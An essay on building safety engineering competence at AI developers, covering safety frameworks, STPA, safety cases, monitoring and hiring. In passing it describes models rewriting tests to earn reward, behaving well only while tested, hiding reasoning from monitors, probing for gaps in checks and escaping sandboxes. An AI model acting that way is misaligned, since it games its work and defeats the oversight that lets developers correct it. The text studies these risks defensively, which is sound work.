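# Building safety engineering competence and review norms inside AI developers

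## What safety work at an AI developer consists of

AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding assistants and agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human involvement). Frontier developers, which train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Since 2023 most of them have hired safety staff, trained other employees, set up internal review bodies and published rules for handling dangerous models. Outsiders can count most of these measures, but it is much harder for them to tell whether the measures have changed a company's decisions. A company can do all of these things and still release the same models on the dates it would have picked anyway.

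Developers' published rules give a reader little information about their safety work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve developers' rules, finds the commitments so vague that a reader can hardly predict a company's decisions or establish afterwards whether it kept its word. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies and gave none higher than a C+. The Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk, concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice. However, the graders relied on public material and on survey answers from only five of the nine companies, and the Institute concedes that it could not check company claims and had to take official reports as true. The grades are therefore probably better evidence of what companies disclose than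 of what they do internally.

A better sign would be a decision that changes even though the change sets the company back. Anthropic may have made one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. All of this comes from a blog post by Amodei, and nobody outside Anthropic can say what the schedule would have been otherwise, but it is harder for a company to delay a model by six weeks for show than to set up a new committee.

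### Five kinds of work under one name

Building safety competence is difficult partly because "safety" covers at least five jobs. People with quite different training do these jobs, and a company can be good at one while neglecting another.

Alignment research is the attempt to make a model reliably behave as its developers intend, including when nobody is checking. For example, a coding model may learn in training to rewrite a test instead of fixing the bug, because both earn the same reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. An alignment researcher notices the problem and changes the training exercises until rewriting the test no longer earns the reward.

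Capability testing measures what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic's testers ran uplift trials on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Such trials measure how much more a person can do with a model than without it, in this case a novice attempting work relevant to biological weapons. A high score does not mean that the model is faulty, since much of the same knowledge helps people doing legitimate biology. Someone other than the testers then has to act on the result.

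Staff in product policy and abuse prevention decide what customers may do with a model and catch those who break the rules. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from Anthropic's research in which a user seeks help with a romance scam over several questions, pretending to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless and only the whole conversation reveals the scam, so Anthropic fails a model that gives an inappropriate answer at any point in it. A model can also refuse too much. One that turns away every question about suicide scores well on a test of refusals but may leave a person in distress without help. The most serious cases involve potential weapons research. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* cites a September 2026 report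 in which Anthropic said it had shut down several potential efforts by scientists to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

Information security means keeping intruders away from the company's systems and above all from the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The everyday work is finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and Amodei says Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 in its internal systems.

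Safety engineering is the discipline of finding how a whole system, including its people, can cause harm, and of designing and checking the measures that prevent it. A safety engineer might ask what happens if the program monitoring a training run crashes on a Saturday: whether the run stops, whether someone is alerted, and whether that person can halt the run without first having to reach a vice-president. The other four jobs all supply parts of the answer, but none of them requires anyone to ask the question. A company that announces it has moved people "to safety" could therefore mean any of the five. In Anthropic's case, the projects were alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

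### From training to release

A model begins in pre-training, where it learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. In post-training, the developer shapes its behaviour, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Testing starts before training ends. After training, the company's own employees use the model (internal deployment), then customers or the public do (external deployment). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the same order as research, internal deployment and external deployment, and the company says a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

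Somebody makes a safety judgement at five points along this path:

1. Before training, the company decides whether it can secure and monitor the model it is about to create. Anthropic's delay belongs here.
2. During training, staff examine intermediate versions and decide whether to carry on. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, of September 2026, the company argued for requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (ideally a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind other safety-critical industries use).
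3. Before internal use, they settle what the model may touch once employees give it real work, such as code, passwords and the internet.
4. Before release, they compare test results with the company's own thresholds, and then release the model, add safeguards or hold it back, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-6.1 Astra.
5. After release, they watch for abuse and for faults that the tests missed, and decide whether to restrict the model or withdraw it.

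The protections change as a model gains wider access. OpenAI says that during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mostly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments with no live internet access. It tests the sandboxes by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once a model has wider access, a sandbox is less useful, and safety depends more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

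The third judgement is the least visible to outsiders. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before broad internal use began. By November OpenAI was describing a review at that stage, one of several changes it dates from a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. This may well be a real change in practice, but the evidence for it is OpenAI's own description. California law provides a partial check by requiring the largest developers to send the state a quarterly summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains.

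Most developers have written a rule in advance for the fourth judgement. The developer names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with an undergraduate science degree to make a biological weapon, and tests for it. If the model crosses that threshold, the company must strengthen protection of the weights and limits on use, and hold the model back until these are ready. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve developers' rules. Nine of the twelve also stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

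The rule works only if the test is thorough, because a model that testers do not push hard can score below the threshold and trigger no duty. Seven of the twelve developers addressed this by saying they would try to bring out a model's full capabilities. Outside testing before release does not assure the public that a model was tested thoroughly. Under a June 2026 executive order, American developers may voluntarily give the federal government access to a model up to 30 days before release. According to CBS News, the standards were still confidential in September, and neither the government nor the developers had to publish results.

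### Why safe parts do not make a safe system

Suppose a developer lets an agent delete old files from its servers overnight. A monitoring program alerts two reviewers whenever a deletion looks wrong, and they read every alert carefully when they arrive at nine in the morning. Each part passes its own test: the agent's error rate is very low, the monitor misses nothing, and the reviewers judge well. One night the agent mistakes a customer's archive for clutter. The monitor raises an alert at one o'clock, and the archive is gone by five past. At nine, the reviewers correctly conclude that it should have been kept. Every component met its specification, but nobody was responsible for making sure that reviewers could act before a deletion went through.

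A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm but has not yet done so. In the example, the hazard is an agent with permission to delete files while nobody is awake to stop it. This hazard was present on every earlier night, even when nothing went wrong. The harm is the customer's loss. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a usable definition of an incident: an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system directly or indirectly causes consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. It also observes that risk arises from tool use and organisational processes as well as from model outputs, which the example illustrates.

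The quiet nights contain no incident under that definition, so a company that learns only from incidents would have had nothing to learn from until the archive was gone. If a power cut had interrupted the deletion, that would have been a near miss, and the company could have found the same gap without losing the archive. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed had relatively stable mechanisms for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

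Legal definitions are narrower still. California's "critical safety incident", as the National Law Review summarises it, covers unauthorised access to model weights, a loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert safety controls. The developer must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The lost archive would probably not qualify. Unusually, the deception item requires no injury, so in that one respect the law covers hazards as well as harms.

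Whether anyone closes the gap before it leads to an incident depends largely on safety culture, the shared habits and assumptions that shape how people in an organisation notice, discuss and act on risk. One of the reviewers may well have spotted the problem in the first week, but fixing it would depend on whether she thought it was her business to mention it, and whether her manager changed the shifts or just told her that the monitor had passed its tests. Documents rarely record such exchanges, and the Future of Life Institute accepts that its focus on observable practices may undervalue safety culture.

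### Published frameworks since 2023

A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules on which risks it tests for, what safeguards it requires and who decides. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They differ in their thresholds, how often the developer tests, and how much it promises to do if a test turns out badly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks as an extra layer of scrutiny for the most severe risks, including those from capabilities that no model yet has. It says conventional risk management may be inadequate for these risks.

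METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the same month that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write one (four more joined later). The frameworks also established new roles and bodies. Anthropic's gave powers to a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's relied on a Safety Advisory Group, whose decisions a board committee now oversees. Some states then made these voluntary frameworks mandatory. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York passed a similar law. Illinois went further in July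 2026, when its governor signed the first requirement for annual independent audits. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes that OpenAI had by then released a separate governance framework designed to match all three states' laws.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that had published a safety framework by September 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Seven published their first version in February 2025, and no developer has joined the list since. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) and the French company Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed them among the signatories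 that had yet to publish a framework.

The content of the commitments has changed. Zhu compared successive versions from seven developers, commitment by commitment, and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated them. This excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, those 230 changes make up a little under half of all material changes. Zhu was the only human coder and used language models to check his coding.

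The best-known case is Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The October 2024 version of the policy replaced this with a promise to act promptly to reduce the interim risk. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic would delay only for as long as it believed it had a significant lead over its competitors. The six-week delay followed later in 2026, and by Amodei's account the company chose it without any incident forcing it to. Someone who had read only the policy would not have expected Anthropic to do this.

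## Safety engineering competence

When Anthropic delayed a model to strengthen its safeguards, the benefit depended on what its staff could do with the extra time. Staff have to find the weak points in a training setup, work out how to fix them, and check that the fixes hold. Safety engineering competence is the ability to do this reliably in day-to-day work, even when a launch is close and colleagues want to move on. A team can have this competence even if no single member does, as long as its members catch each other's mistakes.

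Safety engineering competence is different from research talent. A researcher can run ten experiments, throw away nine and become famous for the tenth, but a safety engineer who catches nine out of ten dangerous misconfigurations has still let one through. The work also requires different habits, since much of it consists of asking dull questions about who changed a file, when, and who else knew. Some excellent researchers are good at this, but a company that hires based on publications will find out only by luck whether it has hired one of them.

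A certificate is evidence that someone passed a course and has some knowledge, but it reveals very little about how they will act when an executive wants a quick answer. Good intentions are easier to mistake for competence, especially in a field where many people chose safety work because the risks worry them. A manager who worries about AI risk can still approve a dangerous run because he does not know what to ask the engineer who set it up. Safety engineers have developed methods for working out what to ask. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps them find hazards, and a safety case helps them argue that they have dealt with those hazards.

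### An isolated run with an internet connection

To test how well a new model can break into computers, a developer's staff might build a practice network of deliberately weak servers and let the model attack them. The network must have no connection to the internet, because a model that picked the wrong target there would attack a real organisation.

Engineers launch these runs from a standard configuration file labeled "isolated". Three weeks ago a colleague opened an outside connection in that file so that the practice servers could download updates, but didn't change the label. Today an engineer starts a run from the file. The launch program finds the label, the manager who approves the run sees it on the request form, and the monitoring dashboard, which takes its status from the same file, shows green. Everybody has followed the procedure, but the model now has a route to the internet.

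An older method, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), might well miss this problem. In an FMEA, engineers go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail and trace the effects. They would ask what happens if the firewall breaks, but this firewall works correctly and lets through exactly the traffic that the file permits. A good analyst could still find the problem by treating the file as a part that can be wrong, though FMEA doesn't specifically direct her to do so.

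Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out STPA, a four-step method, in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst starts from unwanted outcomes and works back to the people and machines that could cause them.

She begins by identifying losses and hazards. The losses are damage to an outside organisation's systems and exposure of its data. The hazard is a model that has instructions to attack and a usable route out of the practice network. She then restates the hazard as a requirement that no run with attack instructions may start while such a route exists, and that if one opens during the run, the run must end before the model can use it.

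Next she draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller gets back. The manager approves or refuses requests. The engineer starts and stops runs through the launch program, which sets up the network from the configuration file, and the model acts inside that network. Information comes back through the request form and the dashboard. She also writes down what each controller believes about what it controls, which Leveson and Thomas call the process model. The manager believes that the network has no outside connection. The diagram shows that this belief comes from the configuration file and that no arrow runs from the network itself to any person.

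In the third step she asks how each instruction in the diagram could be unsafe. She has to consider all four possibilities, which stops her from settling for the first one she thought of.

| How an instruction becomes unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it causes a hazard | The manager approves a run while the network has an outside connection |
| Nobody gives it when safety requires it | The engineer does not stop the run when traffic leaves the network |
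| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager approves a run on Monday, and a colleague edits the file on Tuesday before the run starts |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The engineer blocks outside traffic after an alert, then lifts the block while the model is still active |

Finally, she writes loss scenarios, which explain why sensible people would do these things. In one, the manager approves the run because the form shows "isolated", which the launch program copied from the label. The label is wrong because the colleague who opened the connection was thinking about updates, and no rule linked the two settings. Other scenarios begin with a correct instruction that has the wrong effect. For instance, the engineer presses stop, and the program ends the scoring script but leaves the model's session open.

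Each scenario suggests a remedy. Just before the start, the launch program could try to contact an outside address from inside the practice network, and stop if it gets an answer. An approval could lapse whenever anyone edits the file. The dashboard could take its status from traffic at the network's edge. A competent engineer could probably build all three in a few days, but it was harder to notice that everyone's confidence depended on one line in one file.

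### Arguing that the run is safe

The analyst now has a list of ways the run could go wrong, but the manager still needs a reason to approve the run. A safety case gives that reason in a form others can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to the paper, and other sectors adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, arguing that they should be able to explain why they consider a system safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

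The claim might be that the model cannot reach any system outside the practice network during this evaluation. That covers one model, one network and one week. A manager who used the same document to approve next month's run would have no safety case for that run.

The argument breaks the claim into three parts that someone can check: no outside route exists when the run starts, nobody can open one without stopping the run, and if one opens anyway, a monitor detects the traffic and ends the run before the model can do damage.

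Each part then needs its own kind of evidence. For the first, a failed attempt to reach an outside address from inside the network is enough, but the label is not, because its accuracy is in doubt. For the second, an engineer can try to change the connection during a rehearsal and record whether the run stops. The third needs a timed drill. If the drill takes four minutes from first traffic to shutdown, the author also has to explain why four minutes is short enough.

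Challenge is the part that busy teams are most likely to skip. Whoever writes a safety case wants to conclude that the system is safe, so somebody else has to look for reasons why it is not. A challenger might ask what the connection test covered. If it only requested a web page and got no reply, machines on the network might still be able to pass information out through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a DNS configuration fault on 20 September 2026.

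A safety case also goes out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that a finding expire automatically when one of its assumptions no longer holds. It notes that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. The same rule suits a company's own safety cases. Here, any edit to the configuration file should void the case until someone has repeated the connection test.

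### Three checks that share a mistake

The run in the example passed three checks. Suppose each check misses 1 fault in 100. If the misses are independent, meaning that one check missing a fault doesn't make the others more likely to miss it, the chance that all three miss the same fault is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each check's misses have a common cause that defeats all three checks, such as a wrong label they all rely on. The chance that a fault gets past all three this way is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The remaining misses are independent and let through less than 1 fault in a million. In general, if each check misses a share *p* of faults, and a share *b* of those misses has a common cause, the chance that a fault gets past all three is *bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)³. Reliability engineers call this a beta-factor model. The figures below are illustrative,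 but they show which improvements are worth making.

| Arrangement | Faults that pass every check, per million |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 1 |
| Three checks, 5% of misses with a common cause | about 500 |
| A fourth check added, exposed to the same cause | about 500 |
| Three checks, each twice as accurate, still 5% | about 250 |
| Three checks of the original accuracy, 1% of misses with a common cause | about 100 |

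In this arithmetic, reducing what the checks have in common achieves far more than adding another reviewer, which is the usual response to an incident. A new reviewer who reads the same form adds almost nothing. The averages also understate the risk of relying on checks that share a source, because faults from a common cause come in clusters. As long as the label stays wrong, every run launched from that file will pass every check.

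Nobody can confirm the one-in-a-million figure by testing, either. To be 95% confident that a single check misses no more than 1 fault in 100, a team would have to plant about 300 faults, and the check would have to catch every one. For the three checks together, showing a miss rate below 1 in 2,000 takes about 6,000 planted faults, and showing 1 in a million takes about 3 million. A company that quotes one in a million has almost certainly multiplied the miss rates of the individual checks, and so has assumed, without showing it, that the checks fail independently. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) observes that organisations often multiply small failure probabilities in this way and then ignore the risk.

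Creating independent checks therefore takes skill. For every pair of checks, an engineer has to ask what could make both fail. The cause may be a shared file or piece of software, a manager whom both reviewers want to please, or a deadline that rushes them both. An AI model that monitors another may share its blind spots if the two had similar training. In the example, the connection test is more useful than a fourth approval because its evidence comes from the network itself. The team should then test the checks together by planting one wrong label and seeing whether anything stops the run. Three separate tests, each using a different fault chosen to suit that check, would miss the shared weakness.

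### Trying the methods on machine learning

Researchers have tried these methods on machine learning, though on a small scale and mainly for social and ethical risks. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). They first asked how the practitioners defined, assessed and reduced these risks at work, and what made this hard. They then spent about five minutes introducing each method and ten discussing it, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. They also invited the practitioners to talk through how they would apply each method to a system they had already assessed.

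The practitioners' existing processes were disjointed and inconsistent. The researchers concluded that either method could give these processes a useful structure, but that both would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. Both conclusions are plausible, but a first impression after five minutes shows only whether a method appeals to practitioners, not whether they would use it well or keep using it in the week before a release.

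In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and a partly different group did the analyses themselves. They applied both methods to the development of text-to-image systems at three scopes, making six analyses in all. For each scope, they asked whether the failures and hazards they found could lead to social or ethical risks, and whether any were missing from the literature and media reports. Many of the problems lay in interactions, such as those between models or between development teams, which someone testing a single model would not have examined.

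The researchers reported that four of them had used the methods in training programmes or in industry, but none was an expert with ten or more years in safety engineering. They worked from information gathered in interviews and workshops, and the people who built and evaluated the systems did not take full part in the analysis. The researchers thought that experienced safety engineers and system developers would have improved it. An AI developer would have to bring both groups together, and neither study shows that any company had done so or measures whether the methods reduce accidents. The case for using the methods at AI developers rests mostly on their record elsewhere and on the quality of the reasoning, which is respectable support but much weaker evidence than a trial would provide.

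### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, about two months after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI published the safety case guidelines mentioned earlier. They are much more detailed than a promise to evaluate risks, but they apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment.

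Staff are to document three kinds of safeguard before starting or continuing a training run. For alignment, one of the three, they review training data by hand and with AI agents, fix exercises that a model could pass by cheating, and adjust the grading so that attempts to exploit an exercise lose marks. They also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which this recognition blocks further progress. Automated graders are not allowed to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model that earned marks for its reasoning could learn to hide information that monitors need.

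For containment, staff attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model from the current training run. They also attack every service the model could touch, such as a stored copy of web pages, and keep records of agents' activity in storage that nobody can edit afterwards. For monitoring, they run a live system that aims to catch as many known kinds of misbehaviour as possible. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the training run pauses automatically.

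The operational rules are closer to what safety engineers would recognise as a safety case with a challenger. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them most fully. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to answer it. The case then goes to the head of the research area or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to verify the document's contents. Staff must have a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole.

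ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports two further rules for responding to failures. Staff should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its influence. After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find out how the behaviour arose, and the company should publish its conclusions and notify affected outsiders as soon as possible.

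These rules are good on paper, but the three vetoes could all fail from a common cause. Letting each of three senior people stop a run protects against one of them being careless or under pressure. It gives little protection against an error in the document, since all three read the same one. If the document describes a connected network as isolated, the vetoes give about as much protection as the three checks on the practice network. The dissent helps only if its writer checks something other than the document. A dissenter from the same team may also share its assumptions and deadline, and Bu's account does not make clear how far outside the team the dissenter must be.

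The third step of STPA would bring out problems of timing in monitoring. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If a violation of a critical security boundary looked likely, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they could not. Under those targets, a model could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble. The automatic pause in the September guidelines covers an on-call engineer who is asleep, but perhaps not one who acknowledges the alert and then hesitates. By November, ITHome reports, OpenAI had built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload's further model output within 35 seconds of a stop instruction, so the slowest step is now probably a person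 deciding whether to give one. The Control Room works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual projects do not have to build their own off switches.

OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity. It was still putting the recommendations into practice and expected to revise them. Seven weeks later, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Without seeing one, a reader cannot tell whether the company made quick progress or started to use the name for documents that in September it would have called a step towards a safety case.

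Outsiders have begun to see some of the material. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it says complements its safety cases. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the four claims that one assessor, Apollo Research, will test: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong evaluations do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Because each claim is specific enough to turn out false, this is a better challenge than a general invitation to comment on the company's safety.

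### The objection that AI is too new

OpenAI's explanation of why it falls short is a mild form of a common objection, which is that methods designed for well-understood machines would give AI developers elaborate documents and false confidence. Aviation engineers know how metal cracks and have records of millions of flights, but nobody can work out from first principles what a new AI model will do, and its predecessor may be a poor guide.

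Kroll and colleagues reply that AI is not novel enough to require reinventing traditional ideas of safety. Safety scientists have studied disasters in many industries, and the organisational causes recur whatever the technology. The practice network supports their argument. Nobody needed a theory of how the model thinks to find the outside connection, and such a theory would not have helped a manager who was reading the wrong label. Analysts using STPA need to know that the model must not have a route to the internet, but they don't need to predict what it would do with one.

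This answers the objection for containment, approvals and shutdown, but much less so for claims about what a model is inclined to do. Engineers can test an outside connection by trying it, but they have no comparable test for whether training gave a model an incentive to deceive, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only while it lasts. The 5% in the calculation also stood for accidents. Unlike a crack in metal, a capable model with a task to finish may do something close to searching for the weakest point in an inspection scheme. A model that searches until it finds the one gap common to every check could push the true figure much higher. A sandbox that contained this year's model may also fail to contain the next one.

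Mowshowitz, who takes risks from highly advanced AI very seriously, has a related worry. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* he writes that OpenAI's guidelines, fully implemented, would be "miles ahead" of current practice. He does not think, though, that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusts listing risks one by one. STPA is more systematic than a list, but its users can find hazards only in the control structure they have drawn, and a system cleverer than they are might find a way to cause harm that the diagram omits. Kroll and colleagues set aside questions about hypothetical future AI, so they do not address this worry.

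Developers can therefore hope to make a strong case for containment now, but can make only a weak one for alignment. The weak alignment case matters most once employees start using a model for practical work outside the sandbox, and the September guidelines stop just before that point.

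## Expertise brought in from other fields and rival companies

AI developers need people to write the rules for the stage at which employees give a model practical work, but few of their staff have kept a dangerous system running safely for years. A company can train people to do this or hire people who already can, and hiring is quicker. Imported expertise is the safety knowledge a company gains by hiring or consulting people who learned their work elsewhere. How much it helps depends a good deal on where they learned it.

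### Where the recruits come from

Rival developers are the easiest place to look for experienced safety staff. In early February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, as Head of Preparedness, a post that deals with severe risks from new models. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to work with him on changes across the company. Someone like Scandinaro can start at once because he knows how capability tests work and researchers have no reason to doubt that he understands models.

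He may also have learned the job from many of the same people as his new colleagues, since former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. People can share mistakes just as software can, so if staff at both companies wrongly believe that a certain test would catch a dangerous model, a recruit from one is unlikely to correct the other. He does bring knowledge of how another company handles the same problem, but his move doesn't increase the number of experienced safety staff in the industry.

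Other recruits come from neighbouring parts of the technology industry. By July 2026 OpenAI had hired John Buckley, who had led child safety policy at Google and then worked at the LEGO Group, and Brian Fishman, who had run counter-terrorism policy at Facebook. Both joined the Product Policy team, according to People Matters' *OpenAI's latest leadership hire isn't an engineer*. Microsoft has similarly hired security specialists. These recruits have spent years dealing with opponents who change tactics whenever a company blocks them, and few model researchers have that experience. But Buckley and Fishman's experience is with harm that people do using a product, and it is much less useful when an agent escapes a test environment on its own.

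Public announcements from 2026 name no comparable recruit from nuclear power, aviation or any other industry in which one mistake can kill hundreds of people. Companies do not announce most of their hires, so there may have been some. The clearest example is Heidy Khlaaf, who specialises in checking safety-critical software, including software for nuclear plants. She left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit. In the institute's *After OpenAI's Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she complains that AI companies often ignore safety and security protocols that other industries established long ago. Anthropic has transferred existing employees to safety projects, but this does not bring in expertise from those industries.

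### David Robinson's argument

The best-known call for AI developers to bring in outside expertise came from David Robinson, a departing OpenAI employee, whose essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" was published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. In his three and a half years at the company, he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

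David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety lead, criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems appear. In an NPR interview, printed as WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he accepted that this had worked well for chatbots. But he said agents that act in the world need far more care, and he thought OpenAI was not close to providing it. People Matters quotes his proposal that developers run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that an ordinary human error does not end in disaster. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that AI companies do not know how to do this, "but other people do".

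The advice to hire people from older industries depends on four claims: that those industries have knowledge about how organisations fail, that this knowledge applies to AI, that people bring it with them when they change jobs, and that an AI developer will let them use it.

There is good evidence that older industries know how organisations fail. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, reports that American air traffic control handles more than 44,000 flights a day, with about one fatal accident a year over the past two decades, and that investigators write nearly two hundred pages about a single crash. But aviation's lessons, like those of nuclear engineering, came from disasters, some of them more than half a century ago, as Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI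 safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* points out. Robinson wants AI companies to get things nearly perfect the first time, which no older industry managed. Aviation can teach them how to learn as much as possible from accidents and near misses that a company survives. AI developers had several of those in 2026, so this knowledge would still be valuable, even if it falls short of what Robinson wants.

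It is less clear whether the knowledge applies to AI. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* is an essay by a physicist who worked from 2015 to 2021 among engineers building systems such as guidance for submarine-launched missiles. The physicist thinks that safety researchers who have begun working towards detailed engineering specifications for advanced AI are wasting their time, because nobody can yet specify a model's safe intentions as precisely as an engineer can specify the temperatures a sensor must survive. One reader, who had worked on highly reliable computer networks, commented that such engineering was indeed out of reach for now, but that within about five years the field would either be doing it, have paused to work out how, or be gambling with human survival.

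Robinson concedes much of the objection. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes a second demand from his essay, for new science to ensure that more capable models choose safely when nobody is watching. He told NPR that if models become better at escaping sandboxes than people are at building them, safety will depend on the model wanting to do the right thing. Nuclear engineers have no experience with that problem, so the case for hiring them and using their methods is strongest for containment.

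Robinson's own example weakens the claim that people carry the knowledge with them. He told NPR that when a tired aircraft mechanic ticks the wrong box, other safeguards stop the mistake from causing a crash. Much of that protection lies outside the mechanic's head, in duplicate parts, second inspections, licensing rules and accident investigators whom the airline does not employ. An AI company that hired the mechanic would get someone who knows what a second inspection is for, but it would still have to set one up. Robinson seems to recognise this, since he said that AI lacks such infrastructure and that government could make it an expectation. A recruit can help build the infrastructure, but that takes far longer than hiring her.

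His career is some evidence against the last claim, that the company will let such people use what they know. He helped write OpenAI's rules and saw a dozen launches up close, yet he left convinced that he could not change how the company worked. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental shift, but found this next to impossible at the speed things were moving. When explaining why so many safety researchers had left, Altman told the *New Yorker* that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Altman might still listen to an aviation engineer, who might strike him as more practical, but a chief executive's tastes matter when a recruit's influence depends on his support.

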